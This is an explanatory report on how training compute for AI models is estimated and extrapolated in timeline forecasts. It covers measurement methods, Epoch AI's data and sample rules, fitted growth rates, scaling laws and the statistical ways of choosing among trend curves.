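# The reliability of compute-trend extrapolations in AI timeline forecasts

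## What a compute extrapolation claims

A compute extrapolation is a forecast about artificial intelligence based on how much arithmetic developers use to train their models. A forecaster collects estimates of that quantity for past models, fits a curve to them and extends the curve into the future. Some forecasters predict only how large training runs will be in a given year, such as 2030. Others also claim that a run of a certain size will be enough for some capability, such as doing most paid work as well as people do it, and predict that the capability will arrive in the year the curve reaches that size. OpenAI's 2018 post "AI and Compute" drew wide attention to the method, and many published estimates of when AI will match human abilities now rely on it.

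### Training compute

Current AI models are neural networks, which are very large sets of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training means running examples through the network and adjusting the parameters to improve its predictions. The arithmetic this takes is counted in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s is a rate that describes how fast a chip works.) A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives from the structure of the network that training a language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A model with one billion parameters that trains on 20 billion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

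That sum covers pre-training, the long first phase on general text. Developers then train the model further, to follow instructions or to reason at length, and this post-training also uses compute. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of more than 2,700 models, lists one compute figure per model and does not split it between the two phases. The figures for individual models below are not split either.

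Forecasters extrapolate compute partly because it can be counted, while new ideas have no natural unit. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of posts on the role of hardware in AI forecasts, argues that compute is potentially easier to measure than data or new algorithms, the other two ingredients of progress. Compute has also grown steadily. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that training compute for frontier language models, here the five largest by training compute, has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020. Larger training runs have also usually produced better models. In an analysis from May 2024, Epoch AI attributed about two-thirds of the past decade's improvement in language models to increases in scale, and called compute the best available predictor of broad capability.

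Models trained with more compute usually perform better, but there are exceptions, including a recent one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, OpenAI's GPT-5 beat its predecessor GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI had probably trained GPT-5 with less compute.

### Reading the plot

The table lists four well-known models with Epoch's estimates of their training compute. The fourth column shows how tall each model's bar would be on a chart with a linear scale if the tallest bar were one metre high.

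| Model | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Height on an ordinary chart | Power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | about 1 nanometre | 17.7 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 0.6 millimetres | 23.5 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4 centimetres | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 1 metre | 26.7 |

An ordinary chart is useless for numbers like these, so forecasters plot the last column instead. On such a log-linear plot the dates run along the bottom at even spacing, and each equal step up the side multiplies compute by ten (one order of magnitude). A quantity that grows by the same factor every year then makes a straight line:

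$$\log_{10} C(t) = a + b\,t$$

where *C* is training compute, *t* is time in years and 10ᵇ is the yearly growth factor. Fitting that line to real models is a log-linear fit, and whoever does it has assumed exponential growth from the start.

Real models scatter widely around the line. The table implies that training compute grew by a factor of about 5.8 a year from AlexNet to GPT-3, about 4.5 a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and about 3.9 a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. These differences show how much the slope depends on which models are included, but four hand-picked models are not evidence of a slowdown. When Epoch AI fitted one line to 428 notable models published since 2010, the line accounted for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Much of the remaining variation comes from differences in developers' ambition. For example, within a week of Grok 4's release, the Korean laboratory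 LG AI Research published a model trained with about 1/185 of Grok 4's compute.

Forecasters quote the slope either as a growth rate or as a doubling time, and the two are the same number in different clothes. If compute grows *g* times a year, the doubling time in months is

$$12 \times \frac{\ln 2}{\ln g}$$

For *g* = 5 this gives 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. The same growth is about 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, since log₁₀ 5 ≈ 0.7.

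Small differences in *g* compound quickly. Compute that grows 5 times a year grows 3,125 times in five years, which is the "roughly 3,000 times" that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives for growth to 2030. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for its estimate is 4 to 6 times a year, which corresponds to a five-year multiple of 1,024 to 7,776.

### From a curve to a date

A forecast that ends in a year for some capability depends on a chain of claims:

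1. The estimates of past training compute are correct.
2. The chosen curve describes them.
3. The curve continues.
4. A known amount of compute is enough for the capability.
5. Therefore the capability arrives when the curve reaches that amount.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that some capability needs 10³⁰ FLOP of training compute, 2,000 times what Grok 4 used. If training compute grows fivefold each year, reaching that level takes ln 2,000 / ln 5 ≈ 4.7 years from Grok 4, which gives a date of spring 2030.

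Errors in the claims move the date by very different amounts. If the estimate for Grok 4 is twice too high, the date moves later by one doubling time, about five months. If compute grows 4 times a year instead of 5, the date moves to around the end of 2030. The shift is much larger if budgets for the largest run stop growing, because compute then grows only as the price of arithmetic falls. Epoch AI estimates that chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49 times a year since 2023, and at that rate the same factor of 2,000 takes 19 years, until 2044. If the original trend continues but the capability needs 10³² FLOP, the date is early 2033. If no amount of compute is enough without some new idea, the extrapolation can't give a date, even if the first three claims hold.

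In this example, measurement error barely changes the forecast. Whether the trend continues and how much compute is required can change it by years or decades, and these are also the hardest things to check in advance. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review of forecasting methods, says that extrapolation "assumes continuity" and cannot predict a breakthrough or a plateau. Large language models drafted most of the review's text, and its human authors checked it. The review also discusses the best-known model of the full chain, Ajeya Cotra's Biological Anchors (2020), which bases its compute requirement partly on estimates of how much computation a human brain performs. It says that the step from brain-sized compute to human-level AI is an assumption nobody has demonstrated.

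Cotra's model also shows that "the curve continues" can contain several claims. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that she multiplies three forecasts: how many FLOP a dollar will buy, how many dollars someone will spend on one training run, and how much further each FLOP will go as algorithms improve. The product is effective compute, which counts a FLOP for more when better algorithms get more out of it. Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 shows why this adjustment is needed. Because the forecasts are multiplied, their errors can cancel out, so a forecaster who overestimates growth in spending and underestimates progress in algorithms can still get the year right.

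### What "reliable" can mean

People who call a compute trend reliable may mean that the curve fits past data, that it predicts new data, or that its stated uncertainty is right, so that 90% ranges contain the outcome about nine times in ten. A trend can pass any one of these tests and fail another.

A close fit to past data is the easiest thing for an extrapolation to achieve, and rival curves can often fit equally well. In 2025 the evaluation organisation METR introduced a measure of capability called the time horizon, which is the length of task, counted in the time a skilled human needs, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. METR fitted an exponential curve. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fitted an S-shaped curve to the same kind of data and called a plateau a highly plausible alternative. The paper acknowledges that its estimates, like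 METR's, are all in-sample, meaning that each curve is scored on the data used to fit it. Its curve also has more adjustable parameters, which makes a close fit easier to get. Both curves can fit the past data and still give very different forecasts for 2030.

Testing a curve's predictions requires data that was not used to fit it. A forecaster who doesn't want to wait for new data can run a hindcast, which fits the curve using only the data available at some past date and scores its forecast against what happened next. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one capability score, reports that a hindcast from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated the progress that followed.

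Epoch AI extrapolated training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 at a growth rate of 4 to 5 times a year. This gave 1 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4's actual training compute is estimated at about 2 × 10²⁵. Because the growth rate came from data that included GPT-4, Epoch also fitted only the data from before GPT-3. In that data, compute grew 3.2 times a year across all notable models and 6.9 times a year among frontier models (the running top 10). Extending those rates to March 2023 gives a range of about 8 × 10²⁴ to 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The estimate for GPT-4 falls within this range, but the top of the range is nearly nine times the bottom.

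Stated uncertainty can also mislead. Epoch's 90% confidence interval for the frontier growth rate was 5.9 to 8.0 times a year, which would put the March 2023 model between 4 × 10²⁵ and 1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. For notable models the interval was 2.7 to 3.8 times a year, or about 5 × 10²⁴ to 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 lies outside both ranges. A confidence interval describes how precisely the data determine the slope of the trend line, so this miss does not mean Epoch made a mistake. Forecasting the next large model requires a prediction interval, which is wider because it also allows for the scatter of single models around the line and, ideally, for the chance that the wrong line was fitted. If readers treat the 90% confidence interval as a prediction interval, models will fall outside it far more than 10% of the time.

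Checking the "nine times in ten" claim requires many forecasts with known outcomes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of such forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting.

### A trend over time is not a scaling law

Defenders of compute extrapolation often point to scaling laws, and it is easy to run the two together, since both involve compute and both make straight lines on logarithmic axes. A scaling law relates a model's error to its compute in controlled training runs. Kaplan and colleagues trained many language models of different sizes, the largest with 1.5 billion parameters, and measured the loss, which is the model's average error in predicting the next token. With model size well chosen and enough data, they found

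$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *C*<sub>c</sub> is a constant. Ten times the compute leaves 10⁻⁰·⁰⁵, or 89%, of the loss. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰ times the compute, about a million. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude, though the paper notes that it must flatten out eventually. A later textbook treatment, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the whole thing as a local empirical model because the slope differs from one experimental regime to another.

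That equation does not include time. It comes from experiments in which researchers chose the amount of compute and measured the loss. The growth of compute over time depends on budgets, chip supply and what rival companies do, so it could stop next year for lack of money even if the scaling law is exactly true. Evidence for the scaling law is therefore not evidence that compute will keep growing. Combining the law with the trend does give a forecast, though a narrow one. If compute grows fivefold each year, the million-fold increase that halves the loss takes about 8.6 years.

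Scaling laws also need care even within their own domain. Kaplan and colleagues advised putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) drew on over 400 trained models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, its team built Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data. Chinchilla was clearly better across a large range of tasks, so two models trained with the same compute can be quite different in quality. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that partly reconstructed the original data, later challenged the 2022 paper's confidence intervals.

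Lower loss does not always bring predictable gains in the abilities people care about. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in 18 of them, or 39%. On the others, results were noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or even got worse as the loss fell. Lourie, Hu and Cho allow that better methods may fix some of this. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more hopeful, finding that models with equal loss have similar abilities as long as the mix of training data stays the same, but it also says that the relationship between loss and ability is not always predictable. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of task performance as a challenge. This makes the fourth claim in a dated forecast, about how much compute is enough, harder to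 support.

### Borrowed authority

Borrowed authority is trust in a forecast that rests on the method's success in another field, not on tests in the field where someone is now using it. For example, someone who has baked the same bread for twenty years at sea level might move high into the mountains and set the timer as usual. Their experience gives them a real basis for confidence, and the loaf may turn out fine, but they gained all of that experience at a different air pressure, which affects how bread bakes.

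Compute extrapolation gets some of its credibility from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which described chip making for decades. Sarma and colleagues argue that one strength of trend extrapolation in AI is that similar methods did reasonably well in neighbouring fields, and they cite Moore's law as an example. This is a reason to take the method seriously, but how good a reason depends on how alike the two fields are and on who chose the comparison.

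The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents scenarios for AI progress to 2030, developed with the OECD, and pairs each with a historical analogue. Moore's law is the analogue for continued rapid progress. The analogue for stalled progress is passenger aircraft, whose speed climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. A forecaster in 1960 could have extrapolated from thirty years of rising speeds, a longer record than the one behind Epoch's fit for notable AI models, which starts in 2010.

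## Measuring the training compute of AI models

Most points on a compute plot are estimates, usually made by people outside the company that trained the model. Epoch AI's database, the source of most growth rates quoted so far, has a training compute figure for 1,429 of its 3,731 models, or 38%, according to Epoch AI's *Records*. Some of these figures come directly from a developer's paper. Epoch's staff worked out the rest from what the developer published, which ranges from nearly all the relevant details to almost none.

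### Two ways to do the sum

One method counts the operations. Running a token forward through the network takes a multiplication and an addition for each connection, or about two FLOP per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much again. Together they make up the six FLOP per parameter per token that Kaplan and colleagues derived, so for *N* parameters and *D* training tokens

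$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Training on the same data twice doubles *D*. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its parts, *N* includes only the active parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

$$C \approx \text{chips} \times \text{time} \times \text{peak FLOP/s} \times \text{utilisation}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice. Chips spend much of their time idle until data arrives from memory or from other chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50% as the typical utilisation for large training runs.

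Llama 2-70B, which Meta published in July 2023, is one of the few large models with enough published detail to estimate training compute both by counting operations and from hardware time. Meta trained its 70 billion parameters on a single pass through 2 trillion tokens, so counting operations gives 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 2 × 10¹² = 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta also reported 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100 chips, each with a peak of about 3.12 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. At 3,600 seconds an hour and an assumed utilisation of 40%, the hardware estimate is 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP.

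The two estimates differ by 9%, but the hardware estimate assumes 40% utilisation. It would be 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP at 30% utilisation and 9.7 × 10²³ at 50%, so Epoch AI prefers to count operations whenever it can. A missing hardware detail can cause a larger error than a poor guess at utilisation. MedBERT's developers didn't report which number format they used to train the medical language model, and that alone could change the estimate by a factor of four.

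Counting operations can also be inaccurate, mainly for small models. The original 2017 Transformer had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens. The shortcut of multiplying parameters by tokens by six gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a layer-by-layer count gives 7.0 × 10¹⁸. The shortcut is 38% too high because nearly a third of the parameters are in lookup tables that need almost no arithmetic.

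### When the developer publishes little

For closed models, estimators often have only second-hand reports, as with GPT-4's figure of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggests that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 30 to 50% utilisation, this gives 1.8 to 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The range is narrow, but it depends on the leak being accurate.

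When a model's training compute has been neither published nor leaked, Epoch AI can estimate it from the model's test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models with known compute, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with a given score would have needed. Epoch AI checked this method by holding out models whose compute it knew and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-v2, the method gave 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the true figure was 1.0 × 10²⁴.

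Compute figures inferred from test scores can't be used to study how strongly compute drives performance, because the reasoning would be circular. Epoch advises leaving them out of such analyses. A curve fitted to older models also overestimates the training compute of newer ones, because better algorithms let a new model get the same score with less compute. Epoch declined to estimate Gemini 2.0 Pro's compute this way for that reason.

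Epoch labels each record with a 90% range. The last column below converts that range into time, for compute that grows fivefold a year.

| Label | Typical basis | 90% range, either way | Equivalent in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | Developer reports the compute, or nearly all the inputs | 3 times | 8 months |
| Likely | An important input is ambiguous | 10 times | 17 months |
| Speculative | Plausible ranges for unreported chips and training time | 31 times | 26 months |

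Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a model whose training compute estimate is speculative. If the errors in such estimates are independent, they partly cancel over hundreds of models, and they affect the fitted line much less than any single point. But if a forecaster starts the curve from the latest model to set a compute record, the forecast includes the full error in that model's estimate.

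### Which models enter the series

A trend line also depends on which models are in the sample. Epoch's most widely used sample consists of "notable" models. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Inclusion*, a model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art results or historical significance, or if it was expensive to train. Staff can also add models at their discretion. The citation threshold was lower in September 2025, when Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* put it at 1,000. Growth rates for "notable models" from different years may therefore describe different sets of models.

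The cost rule matters more for the slope. It includes any model that cost more than $1 million to train or at least 1% as much as the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Grok 4 cost an estimated $490 million, so the threshold is now at least $4.9 million. The rule therefore selects models partly by training compute, the quantity on the vertical axis, and its threshold rises as the most expensive models cost more. Cheaper models can still qualify through their citations or users, but to the extent that the cost rule determines which models are included, it raises the recent end of the series and makes the trend line steeper.

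"Frontier" models are a narrower sample. Epoch AI defines them inconsistently across its pages, as either the top 10 or the top 5 by training compute at the time of release. Under both definitions, a model that qualifies at release stays in the series even after larger models surpass it.

Some systems don't fit any series well. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) describes two of them, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which are Go-playing systems that DeepMind published in 2017. Each used over ten times as much compute as any earlier model. No other model used a similar amount until Google's language model Meena in 2020, and no later game-playing system in the 2024 dataset reached that scale. The fitted slope depends on whether these two systems are included.

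The order of the filters also affects which models are included. To compare China with the rest of the world, Epoch AI first took the running top 10 in each region and then kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. A game-playing model in the top 10, such as AlphaGo, takes a place that would have gone to a language model if Epoch AI had filtered by type first.

### What the figure leaves out

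A model's reported compute figure covers only the training run that produced the released model. Post-training has always been the least certain part of that figure. Epoch AI's database has a column for fine-tuning compute, but the column has values for only 7% of models. This gap hardly mattered while developers used about 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training, because omitting post-training left out only about 1% of the total.

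That changed around September 2024 with "reasoning" models, which developers train heavily by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) cites an estimate that compute for this kind of post-training can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, if it started at 1% of pre-training compute, it would match pre-training after eight months. A data series that counted only pre-training would by then miss half the total and understate growth.

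Reinforcement learning also makes the hardware method less accurate, because the chips spend much of their time generating attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pre-training does. Suppose a run splits its chip-hours evenly between pre-training at 40% utilisation and reinforcement learning at 10%. The true average is 25%, so an estimator who assumes 40% throughout would overestimate the run's compute by 60%.

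The figure excludes failed runs and experiments. Companies rarely disclose what they spend on these, but in January 2026 two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish accounts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares each company's reported spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final runs behind its models. It matches each period of spending to the models released one quarter later, because companies spend the money before they release the model. It then compares the results with Epoch's earlier estimate for OpenAI.

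| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

These companies spent between about $3.40 and $9.40 on other research computing for every dollar they spent on final runs. The estimates of final runs' share of spending are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost between $5 million and $51 million, and it falls to 12.2% without the Hailuo models. Z.ai's accounts leave out the cost of hardware it owns, so its true share may be lower. Experiments also use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation than of the spending shown in the table.

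If the share stayed constant, this would not affect the growth rate, because multiplying every point by the same number shifts a line on a log plot without changing its slope. But the data cover too few companies and years to tell whether the share changed.

Number formats complicate the measurement of training compute. Chips can process numbers stored in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and they process the shorter ones faster. For the H800, a version of Nvidia's H100 chip, Denain and Wu use a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and 1.51 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit. Epoch AI counts every operation as one FLOP regardless of format. It estimates that the move to shorter formats improved energy efficiency eightfold over roughly a decade, or about 1.23 times a year. Discounting operations in that proportion would reduce compute growth of 4 times a year to about 3.2. Whether to apply this discount is debatable,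 since developers switched to the shorter formats because models still train well in them.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Until 2025, OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each whole-numbered GPT. GPT-5 broke this pattern, and Epoch AI concluded in September 2025 that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out six months before GPT-5.

Epoch explains that with the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute and cost far less. It estimated that a developer could cut pre-training about tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now needed $20 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training. Epoch calls the tenfold saving a rough estimate from limited data, and the size of the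 effect varies from test to test.

This shows that OpenAI could beat GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't apply the same post-training to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch's explanation is that post-training at that scale takes a lot of specially made data and many experiments, which run slowly on a very large model. OpenAI was also in a hurry, because Anthropic's models were beating its own at coding and many people had been expecting a "GPT-5" since late 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch was unsure how much that mattered.

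All of this is inferred from outside OpenAI, which published no compute figure for either model, and Epoch's estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4.5 has low precision. But the argument doesn't depend on exact numbers, and it explains why a company with more chips than the year before would train a smaller model. OpenAI's total research compute probably increased. Epoch estimated that the company spent about $5 billion on it in 2024 and, based on projections, $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who used final-run compute to measure OpenAI's effort would have seen a decline in a year when its research compute probably grew rapidly.

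A series of the largest models doesn't show the episode at all, because a smaller model sets no record and can drop out of the top 5 or top 10, while other companies' larger runs keep the trend line rising. Such a series is fine for forecasting how large training runs will get, but it is a problem for forecasting capability, because the largest models and the best models were no longer the same. Epoch AI noted that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than 3 times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6 times a year. Fivefold yearly growth would have multiplied compute by 56 over the same period.

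Epoch expected the gap to close. It argued that post-training could not keep growing at that pace for much more than a year, because it would soon make up a large part of total training compute, so GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* (2026), a report from the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经), describes it as OpenAI's largest training project to date, with pre-training on more than 100,000 chips. That fits the forecast, though the report gives no FLOP figure.

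### Closed models of 2025 and 2026

Training compute data is sparsest for the frontier models, where forecasters need it most. Epoch AI's list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP has no estimate for OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-4.1, or for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Epoch includes them because their performance and their developers' resources make that scale likely. It doesn't estimate reasoning models' training compute from their test scores, because the extra compute these models use while answering also raises their scores. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is based on reasoning about how much larger Opus must be than Anthropic's smaller models.

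xAI's Grok 4 has the highest training compute on record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the run took 246 million hours on H100 chips. It based this on what it knew about Grok 3 and on assumptions about how far xAI had scaled up, and it describes xAI's public statements as often vague. At a 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and 30 to 50% utilisation, that many hours gives 2.6 to 4.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Reaching 5 × 10²⁶ would require 57% utilisation or some training in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3 is 4.6 × 10²⁶, so even the ranking of the top two is uncertain.

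In September 2026, Epoch AI's summary of its findings still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, more than a year after the model's release. None of the ten newest items on Epoch AI's *Our latest work* list, which runs to early December 2026, is a compute estimate for a single model.

A rough calculation suggests that Astra's training run was bigger. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days but cites no source. If 100,000 chips ran for that long, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and utilisation of 30 to 50%, the total would be between 6 × 10²⁶ and 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Too many of these inputs are guesses for the estimate to be plotted. The true number would be higher if OpenAI used more chips or 8-bit arithmetic, and lower if some chips were idle for part of the period.

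Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing capacity each of five leading developers uses for research, training and inference. These company totals help in judging how much compute a developer could have used to train a model, but not how much it actually used, as with GPT-5.

### How gaps bend a slope

Missing models bias the slope of the trend line when a model's chance of being missing depends on both its size and its date. If models were missing at random, the slope would be less precise but correct on average.

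Suppose training compute grows exactly fivefold a year across five yearly data points, but the largest models of the last two years are secret, so the recorded values for those years are a third of the true ones. A log-linear fit then gives growth of 3.6 times a year. If the recorded values for those two years are instead three times too high, because estimates exist only for the biggest models, the fit gives 7.0 times a year. If all five values are wrong by the same factor, the fit still gives exactly fivefold growth.

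In a series of the largest models, gaps in recent data lower the estimated slope. When a large model has no compute estimate, a smaller one takes its place or the place stays empty, so the recorded frontier can only be too low. Developers also tend to disclose less about larger models. When Rahman and colleagues surveyed models above 10²³ FLOP in April 2024, they had compute figures for 81 and found another 86 that might belong but lacked confirmed details. The largest downloadable model, the kind outsiders can study best, had used about a fifth of GPT-4's compute. Gaps in early data can instead raise the slope. Epoch AI describes its coverage before 2010 as quite sparse, and if large early systems are missing, the trend line starts too low and climbs too steeply.

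The direction of the bias is less clear for notable models. Secrecy about the largest models lowers the recent end of the trend, while the cost rule and inflated estimates from test scores raise it. Delays in data entry also raise it, because Epoch adds prominent releases within days but can take months to add lesser ones. Big models therefore tend to be overrepresented in the most recent data.

The lack of estimates since Grok 4 does not show that training compute has plateaued. If it had kept growing fivefold a year after Grok 4, the largest run would have reached about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by September 2026. The trend held if Astra used that much, but if it used 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, growth at the frontier had almost stopped for a year, unless another company secretly trained a larger model. The published evidence on Astra is too weak to tell which case is true.

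## Fitting a growth curve and choosing among curves

With dates and compute figures in hand, a forecaster can turn the log-linear fit into a regression by adding an error term:

$$\log_{10} C_i = a + b\,t_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here *ε* is each model's distance above or below the line. The usual method, least squares, finds the level *a* and the slope *b* that minimize the sum of the squared distances.

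In 2024 Epoch AI compared several growth curves on 333 notable models released between 2010 and May 2024. A straight line had a typical (root-mean-square) miss of about 1.8 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 60. The slope is far more precise than that, because distances above and below the line largely cancel. Its standard error is roughly

$$\text{SE}(b) \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}\;\sigma_t}$$

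where *s* is the scatter around the line, *n* is the number of models and *σ*<sub>t</sub> is the standard deviation of their dates. For 333 models spread evenly over 14.4 years, this comes to 0.024 orders of magnitude a year. Around the central estimate of 4.1 times a year, that gives a 90% interval of roughly 3.8 to 4.5.

Epoch AI got 3.7 to 4.6 by bootstrapping, which replaces the formula with brute force. A computer draws 333 models at random from the 333, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It fits the line to this sample, repeats the whole procedure 1,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 90% of the slopes. The method also works for curves too awkward for a formula. (Epoch labels some of its ranges 80% in one place and 90% in another, so the exact percentage deserves little weight.)

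### The first large fit

OpenAI's 2018 post used 15 models. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 models, the oldest from 1952, and groups them into three eras.

| Era | Models | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months (17.0 to 29.3) | 1.5 times |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, regular-scale models | 72 | 5.7 months (4.3 to 9.0) | 4.3 times |
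| Large-scale models, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months (7.7 to 17.1) | 2.3 times |

Their bootstrap also multiplied each compute estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 to allow for measurement error. That allowance now looks too small for closed models, since Epoch AI gives a 31-fold range for its speculative estimates.

The large-scale era is the debatable one. Sevilla and colleagues picked its models by eye, then looked for a statistical threshold that reproduced their choice. They settled on 0.76 standard deviations above the average log compute of models from around the same time. Lowering the threshold to 0.54 lengthens the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months, so the exact cut-off matters little. Whether to separate these models at all matters more, because compute across all models from 2016 to 2022 doubled every 6.7 months. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three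 eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, calls the three eras one of the team's more speculative contributions.

The choice of start date barely changes the estimated doubling time, which is 5.6 months when measured from 2010 and 5.7 months from 2012. People often date deep learning from AlexNet in 2012, but Sevilla and colleagues preferred 2010, when researchers were already training large networks on graphics chips.

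The estimated doubling time depends a good deal on the end date. A fit from AlexNet to December 2017 gives 3.7 months, close to the 3.4 months that OpenAI reported, while extending the fit to February 2022 gives 5.7 months. A slowdown after 2017 can't fully explain the increase, because the models released after December 2017, fitted on their own, have a doubling time of 4.5 months, which is still shorter than that of the whole period.

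A single line fitted to both halves is flatter than the line for either half because there is a drop between them. The line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ FLOP, and the line for the second half starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, about twenty times lower. A few very large models from late 2015 to 2017, including the AlphaGo systems, pull up the end of the first line. Sevilla and colleagues considered whether a single trend had slowed or a separate group of expensive projects had split off from the main trend. They favoured the split because companies had begun to spend far more on some models than before.

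Shortening the window makes the estimate much less precise. By the formula above, halving the window at a constant number of models a year multiplies the standard error by about 2.8, because there are fewer models and they are closer together in time. When Epoch AI used only models released after February 2022, it found growth of 4.4 times a year, with an interval from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval runs from doubling every 20 months, about the pace before 2010, to doubling every 3.4 months, the rate in OpenAI's post. Epoch took the result's consistency with its earlier estimate as a sign that the trend had held, but with an interval that wide, nearly any plausible result would have been consistent with that estimate.

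### Lines that bend

Growth need not follow one straight line on a log scale, so Epoch AI tested three alternatives. A kinked line changes slope at a date called the break point. A line with a jump can also shift up or down at that date. A hyperbolic curve keeps steepening and reaches infinity at a finite date. To fit the two broken lines, Epoch AI tried every break date that left at least ten models in each segment and kept the one with the best score.

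Since more flexible curves fit past data more easily, the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC, adds a penalty for flexibility:

$$\text{BIC} = k \ln n - 2 \ln L$$

where *k* is the number of adjustable quantities in the curve, *n* is the number of models and *L* is the likelihood, which measures how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Lower is better. With 333 models, each extra quantity adds ln 333 ≈ 5.8 points, and the curve has to earn them back by fitting better. As a rough guide, a difference of 10 points corresponds to odds of about 150 to 1.

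Cross-validation is a more direct way to choose a curve. The 10-fold version splits the models at random into ten groups, fits each candidate curve to nine of them and measures its error on the tenth. It repeats this until every group has been left out once, then selects the curve with the smallest average squared error.

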